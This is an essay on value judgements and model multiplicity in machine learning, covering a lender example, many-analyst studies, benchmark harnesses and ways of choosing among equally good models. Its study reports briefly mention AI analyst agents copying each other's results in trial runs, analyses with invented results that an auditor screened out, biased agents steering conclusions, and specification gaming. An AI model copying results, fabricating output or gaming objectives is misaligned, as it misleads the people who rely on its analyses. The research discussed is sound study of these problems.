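Suppose the lender's learning algorithm returns model A with one random seed and model B with another, and the lender has no reason to expect either to be more accurate. The lender can keep whichever model it happened to train first. If doing so isn't a value judgement, then underdetermined choices don't always require values.

The choice of random seed arguably isn't a value judgment, because nobody prefers seed 7 to seed 8 for moral reasons. Most developers never see the models that other seeds would have produced, so they can't have weighed them against each other. Johnson suggests that people who stop giving reasons make a practical decision to stop. Sterkenburg likewise argues that this presupposes that developers actively make such a decision.

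The opposite answer is that the lender could have compared the two models' effects and didn't. Streppel (2024), in *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, writes of developers who look only at performance that "not taking a stance is also taking a stance". If model A refuses more first-time borrowers than model B, a lender that leaves the choice to the seed also takes a stance, because it treats this difference as unimportant. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, warned that scientists who make value decisions haphazardly leave part of their method out of control.

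Both answers are partly right, because the lender makes two choices. It needs no motive for choosing seed 7, but once an applicant complains, it does need to defend its policy of letting the seed decide. That defence will be a value judgement, such as that the difference between the models is too small to matter or that a random choice is fair. A lender that knows the models differ and still uses the seed has accepted such a judgement, at least implicitly, while one that doesn't know hasn't made it.

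Whether a random choice is fair also depends on how the lender makes that choice. Suppose 90 of every 100 seeds lead to model A and the other 10 to model B. An applicant whom only A would refuse has a 90% chance of refusal, compared with 10% for an applicant whom only B would refuse. To give them equal chances, the lender would have to train both models and toss a coin. It would do so because it thinks equal chances are fair, so here the random choice itself would have a moral motive.

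### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

Stamenkovic, in *The gap and the error arguments for values in science*, calls underdetermination and inductive risk the two main arguments for the influence of non-epistemic values on scientific reasoning. Intemann's criticism doesn't affect Rudner's argument from inductive risk, which requires only one hypothesis that might be false and no rival theories. Sterkenburg doesn't assess this argument but notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest of its kind.

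Rudner argued that nobody can accept a hypothesis without deciding how much evidence is enough. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also quoted a textbook's admission that the usual statistical thresholds, such as 5%, had no strict theoretical justification.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting hypotheses would require value judgements and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept them. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet may want to give it to a pet monkey. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it can't suit both, because a mistake would be much worse for the child. If it instead reports the probability that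 the batch is safe, each can decide whether to use it.

A credit agency could do the same for lenders without knowing their costs. If it reports that an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, different lenders can use that figure to reach different decisions. A lender that loses five times as much from a default as from a lost customer will refuse the loan, since its cut-off is 5/6, while a lender that loses the same amount from each will approve it.

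Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 70% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, and so has to decide whether the evidence for that is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection weighty. He saw other difficulties too, since there was no satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to his own view, although they wouldn't rescue the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

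Sterkenburg points out that people usually cite Jeffrey's proposal as if it had no such problems. Drawing on the philosophers Stephanie Harvard and Eric Winsberg, Sterkenburg adds that having a degree of belief is different from producing a probability for others to use, which requires building a statistical model, with all the choices that involves.

One such choice is how to score probabilities. Suppose a credit agency tests two models on 100 similar borrowers, 95 of whom repay. One model gives each borrower a 99.9% chance of repaying, and the other gives each 80%. The table shows each model's scores and its cost to two lenders that use it, counting a lost customer as one unit. The log loss uses natural logarithms, and lower figures are better throughout.

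| Prediction for every borrower | Brier score | Log loss | Cost if a default counts 5 | Cost if a default counts 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.050 | 0.35 | 25 | 495 |
| 80% | 0.070 | 0.29 | 95 | 95 |

An agency that uses the Brier score will choose the model that predicts 99.9%, which is better for the lender with the lower cost of default. An agency that uses log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, will choose the model that predicts 80%, which is better for the other lender. The agency therefore can't leave every decision about errors to its customers. But a model that predicted 95% would beat both models on both scores, and it would lead each lender to the cheaper decision. Jeffrey's proposal works well when developers can estimate probabilities accurately, but Rudner's objection has more force when they must choose between imperfect models.

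Some philosophers still defend Jeffrey's side. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that supporters of the inductive-risk argument have refuted neither Jeffrey's objection nor Isaac Levi's. Levi distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and held that only decisions about action presuppose value judgements. Norton similarly thinks Rudner showed only that scientists make ethical judgements as members of society.

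These replies are stronger in a physicist's case than in the lender's. The lender's classifier approves or refuses people, so setting the cut-off is a decision about how to act, even by Levi's standard. The developer can avoid that decision by supplying probabilities, but then the lender has to make it.

### Trade-offs that evidence can settle

Many philosophers hold that developers need moral values when two aims conflict. Grote and Buchholz dispute this in *Shaking up the dogma* for the supposed conflict between accuracy and interpretability (roughly, how well people can understand how a model works). They count a trade-off as real only if no available option satisfies both aims and the choice is hard, because each option is better in some way and neither is clearly better overall. If a developer can remove either condition, no trade-off remains.

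Sometimes a model can be both accurate and easy to interpret. Rudin has shown that three simple rules, which use only a person's age and number of past crimes, predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. This is harder with images, but Grote and Buchholz describe a neural network for mammograms that compares parts of an image with typical examples, much as a doctor might. It shows doctors which areas it used and is nearly as accurate as the best models.

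In other cases, one aim is clearly more important. Researchers treat AlphaFold's predictions as hypotheses to check by experiment, and Grote and Buchholz conclude that these researchers should choose the most accurate model even if nobody understands how it works.

The conclusion about AlphaFold follows only if the goal is prediction. A biologist who wanted to know why proteins fold as they do would face a harder choice. Grote and Buchholz say that the purpose must be clear before evidence can settle a trade-off. Their argument therefore supports the view that people can use values to define a problem and epistemic reasons to solve it.

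In the mammogram example, an interpretable model with "close to" the best accuracy may still make more mistakes. If it is right one percentage point less often, ten more women in every 1,000 get a wrong result. The difference wouldn't matter if doctors could use the model's explanations to catch at least that many mistakes, which researchers can test. Grote and Buchholz report that in one experiment, people who used a simple model could follow its predictions more easily but didn't make better decisions or correct its mistakes. They advise caution about such studies because the participants usually weren't experts. If the explanations didn't help doctors, someone would have to decide whether patients' interest in an understandable diagnosis was worth the extra errors.

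Grote and Buchholz also cite Beigang's proposal to use methods from causal inference to revise the two fairness standards in the COMPAS dispute so that one model can meet both. A mathematical proof can establish that the revised standards are compatible, but not that they still capture what people found unfair.

### Which values should count

In *The new demarcation problem*, Holman and Wilholt (2022) report a general consensus among those who study values in science that values necessarily play a role, and ask which influences are legitimate. Streppel takes up this question for machine learning. The paper helps with choices that both sides agree involve values, but it isn't evidence against Sterkenburg, because Streppel assumes that machine learning is value-laden.

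Some proposals in Streppel's survey endorse or reject particular values, such as fairness, while others allow any value that doesn't harm performance. Heather Douglas looks instead at the role a value plays. She holds that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but may not replace it. If the lender breaks a tie in favour of the model that refuses fewer first-time borrowers, it may say that it chose the model for their sake, but not that the model is more accurate.

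Streppel's own test is whether a model suits its purpose in the setting where people will use it. A system that helps doctors with diagnoses may be accurate everywhere and still do harm in a region where doctors trust it too much. The test also lets people reject a purpose altogether. It is less useful when two models suit an acceptable purpose equally well, or when people disagree about the purpose.

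### How each side would classify the choices

The table shows how each side would probably classify some typical choices. One column is for people who stress epistemic reasons, as Sterkenburg does, and the other for people who see values throughout, as Johnson does.

| Choice | Those who stress epistemic reasons | Those who see values throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a default as five times as bad as a lost customer | Value-laden, as part of defining the problem | Value-laden |
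| Choosing a fairness standard | Value-laden, as part of defining the problem | Value-laden |
| Using the same detectors all over an image | Epistemic | Epistemic in motive, though the setting may add values |
| Preferring a simpler model | Epistemic if it reflects facts about the subject | Value-laden, since it can reproduce existing inequalities |
| Using squared error because it is easier to minimise | Practical, and partly arbitrary | Value-laden |
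| Using seed 7 instead of seed 8 | Arbitrary | Arbitrary, but the policy of using one seed is value-laden |
| Breaking a tie in favour of first-time borrowers | Value-laden | Value-laden |

They agree about more of these choices than the general debate suggests. The main disagreements are about simplicity, convenience and chance, and evidence can narrow them. For example, a developer can check whether a simpler model makes more mistakes about women, or whether different seeds lead to different decisions for the same people. If a choice makes no difference to anyone, it hardly matters whether we call it arbitrary or value-laden. If it does, a developer who knows this and keeps the choice needs a reason that the affected people could accept.

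Some effects don't come from a deliberate choice. Nyrup (2022), in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, lists specification gaming as a source of values alongside problem formulation and inductive risk. In specification gaming, a system meets its stated objective in a way its developers didn't intend. For example, a model the lender trains to avoid recorded defaults might favour people whose missed payments take longest to reach the records. Nobody at the lender chose to favour them, so a list of the developers' decisions wouldn't reveal this effect.

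## What is lost when only one result is reported

Suppose the lender reports only that model A classified 85% of the test applicants correctly. A reader can't tell that model B did almost as well, or that the lender chose to count a payment three months late as a default. The lender may lose little by picking A over B, according to the argument from ties, but the reader loses more because she can't check whether another reasonable choice would have given a different answer. Researchers have measured how much results can depend on such choices by giving many analysts the same data and question.

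### Many teams, one data set

In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same records of red cards in soccer to test whether referees were more likely to send off players with dark skin. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) recall in *ForkSCOPE* that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. At the low end, dark-skinned players had slightly lower odds of a red card than light-skinned players, and at the high end they had nearly three times the odds.

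In 2022, 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about immigration and social policy and disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. The organisers classified each team's choices to try to explain the spread in results. According to Balaji and colleagues, the factors the organisers identified explained only 2.6% of the variance, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

A 2024 study of 164 finance teams used the term "nonstandard error" for the variation between teams that analyse the same sample. This variation was about as large as the standard error, which covers only the variation from one sample to another. A reader who sees one team's margin of error may therefore see only about half of the uncertainty. But few people can check a result this way, because the study took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work.

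### 150 AI analysts and one market

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated the finance study with AI agents in about 25 hours, at a cost of $1,558. They gave 150 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude models, every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The data have about seven billion rows. Each agent worked in an isolated computing environment because agents in trial runs had found and copied each other's results.

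The agents tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed. For each one, an agent chose its own measure, wrote its own code and estimated the average change per year. The table shows the median estimate, the interquartile range (the width of the band that holds the middle half of the estimates) and the choice that best explained the differences.

| Subject | Median change per year | Interquartile range | Most influential choice | Variance explained by that choice |
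|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 points | Signed or absolute values | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.21% | 0.43 points | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Realised spread (roughly, what dealers earn on a trade) | +4.75% | 5.28 points | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 points | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | +3.08% | 0.54 points | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
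| Price impact of trades | −10.31% | 10.34 points | Which measure to use | 62% |

For four of the six hypotheses, the interquartile range was more than three times the median agent's standard error.

Trading volume is the clearest case. Agents that counted dollars found that volume rose by about 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, and among agents that made the same choice, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 percentage points. Both results can be true if the price of a share rose by roughly 11% a year, because the total value traded would then rise even as the number of shares traded fell. A report that gave only one result would be accurate, but its readers could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

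The disagreement about volume comes from an ambiguous question, so defining "volume" would remove it. Disagreement about other hypotheses can't always be removed this way. To study market efficiency, many agents measured autocorrelation, which shows whether one price movement helps to predict the next. The median change was −0.6% a year among agents that kept the plus or minus sign and +1.6% among those that ignored it. For three of the six hypotheses, no single choice explained more than 21% of the variance, so readers would have learned little from knowing just one choice.

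Gao and Xiao then tested whether review would bring the agents' estimates closer together. Two AI reviewers criticised each report, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Estimates moved away from the median slightly more often than towards it.

Next, each agent read the five reports with the highest ratings and revised its work again. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the interquartile range fell by 80% to 99%. But their switches between measures suggest imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the top reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switches should have been in one direction. Agreement among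 analysts who have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they have found the best method.

Agreement can also come from using similar analysts. Gao and Xiao gave the original task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's models, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. Anyone who used only these agents would hardly have noticed that volume could be measured differently. Even the 150 Claude agents used a narrower range of methods than the human teams. All of them estimated a trend by ordinary regression, and none used an approach based on relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had chosen. Gao and Xiao think the wording of the instructions may be partly responsible.

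### When everyone must estimate the same thing

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, removed the kind of ambiguity that divided the agents on trading volume by telling every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. In the soccer data, it was the difference between dark-skinned and light-skinned players in the probability of a red card, after adjusting for other factors. The other two data sets came from an experiment on programmers who used AI assistance and from surveys of American voters. Four language models produced 4,946 analyses in total.

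The agents still disagreed. They had to use the voter surveys to estimate how watching television news relates to the match between people's ideology and their views on policy. Even among analyses that passed a validity check, some estimates were positive and others negative. The agents had adjusted for different numbers of factors, used different kinds of regression, and combined the survey years in different ways. A precise question therefore removes only some of the disagreement that Gao and Xiao found.

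A detailed report can narrow the range much further. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one of the 29 human teams that had analyzed the soccer data, and let them fill in whatever the team had left out. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, and none of the undocumented choices changed the conclusion. For that analysis, someone who read only the team's result lost little by not seeing the missing details, but also didn't see what the other 28 teams found.

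Reports often leave out many of the decisions made in an analysis. Balaji and colleagues compared code with prose for 204 of the AI analyses of the soccer data and 19 of the human ones. From the prose alone, they could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared only in the code. Some omissions could matter, because a technical choice, the method of calculating standard errors, explained more than any other choice about whether an AI analysis supported the hypothesis.

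### Estimating an effect and choosing a predictor

These studies estimate effects, whereas the lender wants predictions. The lender can wait to see who repays and count each model's mistakes, so a poor choice in building a model tends to show up as a higher error on new cases. A poor choice in estimating an effect may never show up, because nobody can observe how many red cards a player would have received with a different skin colour.

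The two tasks can even call for opposite choices. Suppose the lender sends a reminder letter to 1,000 borrowers picked at random and no letter to another 1,000. It then records who pays the next instalment late and who eventually defaults.

| | Letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the next instalment late | 100 of 200 defaulted | 200 of 400 defaulted |
| Paid it on time | 40 of 800 defaulted | 30 of 600 defaulted |
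| All borrowers | 140 of 1,000 defaulted | 230 of 1,000 defaulted |

The letter cut the default rate from 23% to 14%. But an analyst who adjusts for late payment will find no effect, because 50% of late payers and 5% of punctual payers default whether or not they received the letter. The letter works by making people pay on time, so the adjustment removes the effect the analyst wanted to measure. Late payment is extremely useful for predicting who will default, however, and leaving it out of a model built for that purpose would be a mistake.

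Averaging two models' predictions usually reduces their error, as Eaton and colleagues' identity shows. But a 6.1% rise in dollars and a 4.6% fall in shares average to a rise of about 0.8%, which doesn't describe the change in any actual quantity.

For a lender who chooses a model by held-out error, the many-analyst studies are therefore relevant to the choices that held-out error can't test, such as what counts as a default and which applicants belong in the test set. Two lenders who define default differently can each report 85% accuracy and mean different things by it. The studies don't show that choosing a model by held-out error is as poorly justified as the analysts' choices were.

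### Whether the alternatives are any good

A strong argument for reporting one result is that many of the alternatives are worse. If three out of four analysts in the reminder-letter example adjusted for late payment, most of the analyses would find no effect, even though the letter prevents 90 defaults per 1,000 borrowers. Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad have raised a similar objection to multiverse analysis, in which researchers run all defensible versions of an analysis and report how the result varies. According to Balaji and colleagues, Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that most such studies don't justify the alternatives they include.

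The natural remedy is to screen the alternatives for validity. Bertran and colleagues had a separate AI auditor read the full record of each analysis, including the code and its output. The auditor checked for faults such as invented results, the wrong target quantity and missing measures of uncertainty. It passed 67% of the analyses.

The researchers also gave some agents biased instructions. Some instructions called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, which made only a modest difference, and others told the agent to search for evidence in its favour. The share of agents that judged the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set, between those with the most sceptical instructions and those told most strongly to find support. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses by agents told to find support, compared with about 22% of the rest.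 Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so an analyst who wants a particular answer can often get it using methods that pass inspection.

Gao and Xiao screened methods before anyone had seen the results. They applied their procedure to ten papers from a leading management journal. One agent reproduced each paper's main estimate, and another listed the options at every step, such as which cases to include and how to define the outcome. An independent agent then rated each option by whether it addressed the same question, suited the study's design and differed from the other options. This agent also decided in advance how to test for significance. A fourth agent wrote a program to run the surviving combinations, and another checked the code. The median cost was $56 per paper.

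The agents reproduced all ten published estimates. They listed 1,857 options, of which the screening agent rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The surviving combinations produced 1,755 estimates. The table gives the results for five of the papers, which Gao and Xiao keep anonymous.

| Paper | Estimates | Same direction as published | Same direction and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
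| A | 216 | 100% | 30% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% |
| F, main result | 96 | 100% | 67% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% |

The test strengthened paper A's claim about the direction of the effect and weakened its claim about the size. All 216 estimates had the same sign as the published one, which is better evidence of direction than one estimate could be. But paper A had adjusted for factors measured after the policy took effect, which can cause the same problem as adjusting for late payment. Without those adjustments, the typical estimate was about half the published one.

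Paper C studied a treatment applied to whole areas but calculated significance at a finer level. If a policy covers ten counties with 100 shops each, the 1,000 shops don't give 1,000 independent tests of it, because other events in a county can affect all its shops. When the agents calculated significance by area, the p-value of the paper's own estimate rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. The typical estimate was slightly larger than the published one, so the problem was the certainty of the result, not the size or direction of the estimated effect.

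The reply that the alternatives are worse does not hold for paper E, where the published method was the weaker one. Some places adopted the treatment earlier than others, and paper E included places that already had it in the comparison group. When the agents removed those comparisons, most estimates pointed in the opposite direction. The screening agent rated the main published method invalid in three of the ten papers.

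Paper J shows why counting significant results isn't enough. Nearly half of its estimates were significant in the published direction. But 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" on an outcome from before the treatment, which the treatment couldn't have caused.

The published papers said little about many of the choices that mattered most. Five papers explicitly reassured readers about a choice, but their own data didn't support the reassurance. One stated that calculating significance at the level of treatment made no difference, yet every main result lost significance when the agents calculated it that way. But when authors had named and explained an important choice, the test often supported them.

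These percentages don't measure the chance that a paper is wrong, because a real effect can miss the significance threshold in a small data set and similar methods each count separately. Gao and Xiao chose only some of the ten papers at random, so the results don't show how common fragile findings are.

The outcome of screening also depends on which model or person does it. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure with an OpenAI model, it reached the same overall verdict as the original agent on six of the ten papers and agreed on 66% of the options that could be matched. For one paper, no estimate was significant under the test the original agent chose, but 38% were significant under the test the OpenAI model chose. Statisticians might also disagree about which of those tests to use. Screening can rule out clear mistakes, but where experts accept more than one method, readers need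 to see the results of each.

### One model, two scores

People who compare general-purpose AI models face a similar problem, because a model's score depends partly on the software around it, called a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests.

ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, has two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on its previous work.

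Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard scores of two leading models in two posts from November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the higher scores. Claude Fable 5.2's higher score presumably comes from the adapter too, since ARC Prize uses only these two harnesses.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
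|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 8.7 points with one harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2.3 points with the other. A reader who sees the results for only one harness won't learn that the winner changes with the other.

Neither column is wrong. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, so a difference in scores is easier to attribute to the models themselves. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that this interface can hide what a model can do. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. The adapter score is more relevant to someone who will use a model with those settings.

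Publishing both scores is easy once someone has run both tests. ARC Prize did so in September 2026, when OpenAI launched an earlier version of Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The Next Web reports that OpenAI relied on the higher score to announce that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

Set-ups often differ in other comparisons too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models to compare their abilities. It notes that the scores from outside sources generally come from different harnesses for different models, even on the same test.

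### Rankings that survive a change of data

There is good evidence that not every change of set-up or data reverses the order of the models, so a single ranking can still be useful. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a data set the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 pictures each, but otherwise as different from it as possible. They used unrelated categories and selected pictures from the web by their captions, without human labelling. They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on each data set, with the same tuning budget for each design.

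The nine designs came out in exactly the same order. If the two rankings had been unrelated, the chance of this would have been 1 in 362,880. Accuracy fell from 57–85% to roughly 40–60% on the new data, but the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as the weakest on both datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet provides stronger support for claims about which models are better than for claims about how accurate they will be on other data.

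The nine designs span about a decade of progress, so the gaps between many of them were large. Models with similar scores change rank more easily. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on newly collected pictures. In one comparison, nine of the top 13 models changed rank, but none moved by more than one place. The top two, which had both scored 96.2% on the original pictures, swapped places.

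The size of the gap also matters for language models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the available scores. The predictions put two models in the right order 88% of the time when their true scores were at least two points apart, and 92.1% when they were at least five points apart. Predictions this good would be impossible if each benchmark ranked models independently of the others.

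Language models, as companies release them, rank differently on different tests. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. Even two mathematics tests had only about this level of agreement.

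Part of the explanation is that some models have been trained more on certain tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that developers increasingly train models on material relevant to the tests. This can make one family of models look better than another, though it isn't cheating, since the material doesn't contain the test questions.

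Zhang and colleagues therefore gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, and it improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The study covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement on related mathematics tests with a method that needs no training data.

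The ranking after the extra training shows which model would do best once a developer has adapted it to a task. A hospital that plans to adapt a model to its own records needs this ranking, while one that will use a model unchanged needs the original scores. Zhang and colleagues also regard the two as complementary.

When a benchmark mixes very different kinds of data, the choice of what to include can decide which model ranks first. *Position* (2026), an analysis of ten leaderboards, found fairly stable rankings on two popular tests of language models, but on a leaderboard that combined data from unrelated sources, the order often reversed depending on which subjects had priority.

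A stable ranking helps a lender decide what type of model to build. It would be a good reason to prefer one design to another even if next year's applicants were somewhat different.

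## Ways of deciding with several good models

A lender with two equally good models still has to answer the next applicant. It can average the models' predictions, ask a person to decide when the models disagree, pick the simpler or fairer model, or choose between them at random. It can also keep both models and set a rule for what to do when they disagree.

| Option | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
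| Average the predictions | Lower squared error without new data | Hides which cases are in dispute |
| Ask a person when models disagree | Extra judgement where the models are least reliable | Staff time |
| Choose the simplest good model | People can check and correct it | Sometimes a little accuracy |
| Choose the fairest good model | Smaller gaps between groups | A search, and a decision about what is fair |
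| Randomise | A chance for people in dispute | More mistakes, if the lender draws a model for each person |
| Keep the whole set and use a decision rule | An honest range of possible results | Someone must choose the rule |

### Averaging the predictions

Averaging usually takes the least work, and by Eaton and colleagues' identity, it lowers squared error whenever equally good models disagree. For yes-or-no predictions, the lender can take a majority vote. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, point out that this minimizes the average disagreement with a good model drawn at random. They think majority voting suits governments, which have a special legal duty to be consistent.

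But averaging forecasts can lead to bad decisions. The Queensland forecasts split almost evenly between an evening and a morning peak in electricity demand. Suppose demand is normally 80 units and peaks at 100. The average forecast then shows two peaks of 90, which hardly any model predicts. A power company that planned for the average would be ten units short at the peak, whichever group of models was right.

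Climate scientists often average the forecasts of many models, partly because the combined forecast has matched past climate better than the individual models did on average. The economist Charles Manski (2026) warns in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that this may simply follow from the mathematics of squared error. The gain in accuracy is real, but it isn't evidence that the models are collectively right. The best single model may still beat the average, and averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share.

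### Asking a person when the models disagree

A lender that keeps the models' separate predictions can see which applicants the models disagree about. If the models are equally accurate, a loan officer only has to be right more than half the time on those cases to reduce the number of mistakes.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, tested this idea on five collections of medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each collection and each of four network designs, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. They trained another 500 to compare smaller and larger networks, for a total of 1,500.

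A network's validation score was a poor predictor of its test score. In one group of 50 networks, test accuracy varied by as much as 16 percentage points, although the ultrasound test set had only 156 images. Using 95% intervals, Lockfisch and colleagues could distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment from the best network in the same group.

Overlapping intervals make the networks look more equal than they are, and the researchers also used McNemar's test, which is more sensitive. For one design on the CT scans, the test could not distinguish the best network from only 6 of the other 49. That count is probably too low, since the best of 50 networks owes part of its lead to luck. Even so, in every group there were at least a few networks that the test could not distinguish from the best.

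The share of images on which at least one of the 50 networks disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasounds, each figure coming from one particular network design. Even in the ultrasound case, two networks drawn at random gave the same diagnosis about 89% of the time, so swapping one for another would change only about one diagnosis in ten.

Lockfisch and colleagues propose using an ensemble of several networks and accepting a diagnosis only if all of them agree. A doctor decides the other cases. With one network design, two single networks agreed on 95.9% of the CT scans. Two ensembles of ten networks agreed on 97.5% of the scans that the first ensemble decided, even with the scans that the second ensemble left to a doctor counted as disagreements. The diagnoses that the ensembles made were also more accurate. For breast ultrasounds, agreement measured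 this way fell from 90% to 88% with the same design, presumably because the second ensemble left so many cases to a doctor.

The main drawback is the number of cases that people must review, which can rise quickly as the ensemble grows. Suppose each network has an independent 10% chance of dissenting about a patient. A doctor would then have to review the case 18% of the time with two networks, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Lockfisch and colleagues accept that a less strict rule than unanimity may work better in practice.

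More accurate networks also tend to disagree on fewer cases. On retinal scans, a network with almost four times as many parameters raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 networks agreed rose by about ten points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and overall agreement barely changed, but the networks disagreed about different patients. Black and colleagues had argued that more complex models could increase disagreement even as they became more accurate. The two results suggest that the effect of complexity on disagreement depends on how much accuracy it adds.

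Deferral can't catch the errors that all the networks make. Lockfisch and colleagues found some among the chest X-rays, and doctors may check unanimous diagnoses less carefully. The study also didn't test whether doctors do better than the networks on the disputed images, which may be hard for everyone.

### Choosing the simplest good model

In an April 2026 keynote, Rudin presented the existence of many good models as an opportunity. If many models predict about equally well, some are likely to be simple, particularly when outcomes are noisy. An institution then has no good reason to use a model that nobody can understand.

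One of Rudin's examples is a set of models for choosing which manholes to repair in New York City's power grid. The first models seemed accurate, but the engineers couldn't understand their recommendations or correct their faults. Simpler models let the engineers find mistakes, and accuracy improved. Another example is a public competition on credit data from the company FICO. The organisers assumed that entrants would need complicated models and asked them to explain those models afterwards. Rudin's team matched the accuracy of such models with a scoring system that fits on one slide. Rudin thinks researchers had underestimated simple models because older algorithms were bad at finding them.

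Rudin argues for choosing a simple model when it predicts as well as the others, because people can check it. Manski objects to choosing the simplest hypothesis because there is no serious foundation for thinking that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, but Rudin's argument doesn't depend on that assumption.

The choice is harder when the simple model is slightly worse. Rudin's team studied a model that predicts breast cancer years ahead from mammograms, and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. They built a much simpler model based on these differences, and it performed nearly as well. A hospital would have to decide whether a warning that doctors can inspect is worth a small loss of accuracy.

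Choosing the simplest model also seldom leaves just one candidate. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites work showing that extra selection criteria don't remove the multiplicity of deep-learning models, and that some multiplicity is inevitable with finite data. Rudin therefore wants algorithms to return all the good models instead of one. Users could then discard any that break a rule they care about, for example by counting a higher income against an applicant. Rudin's group has built such a system for decision trees.

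### Choosing the fairest model, or the most flattering

Black and colleagues make a similar argument about fairness. If equally accurate models differ in how they treat social groups, a developer can choose a fairer one without losing accuracy. A US lender may be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally, if a less harmful practice would meet its business needs equally well. An equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups could be such a practice, so a lender that looks only at accuracy takes a legal risk.

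In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that organisations using algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models and use them. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose starting the search by comparing different types of model, which takes fewer resources than trying many settings within one type. They demonstrate this on US mortgage data from 2021.

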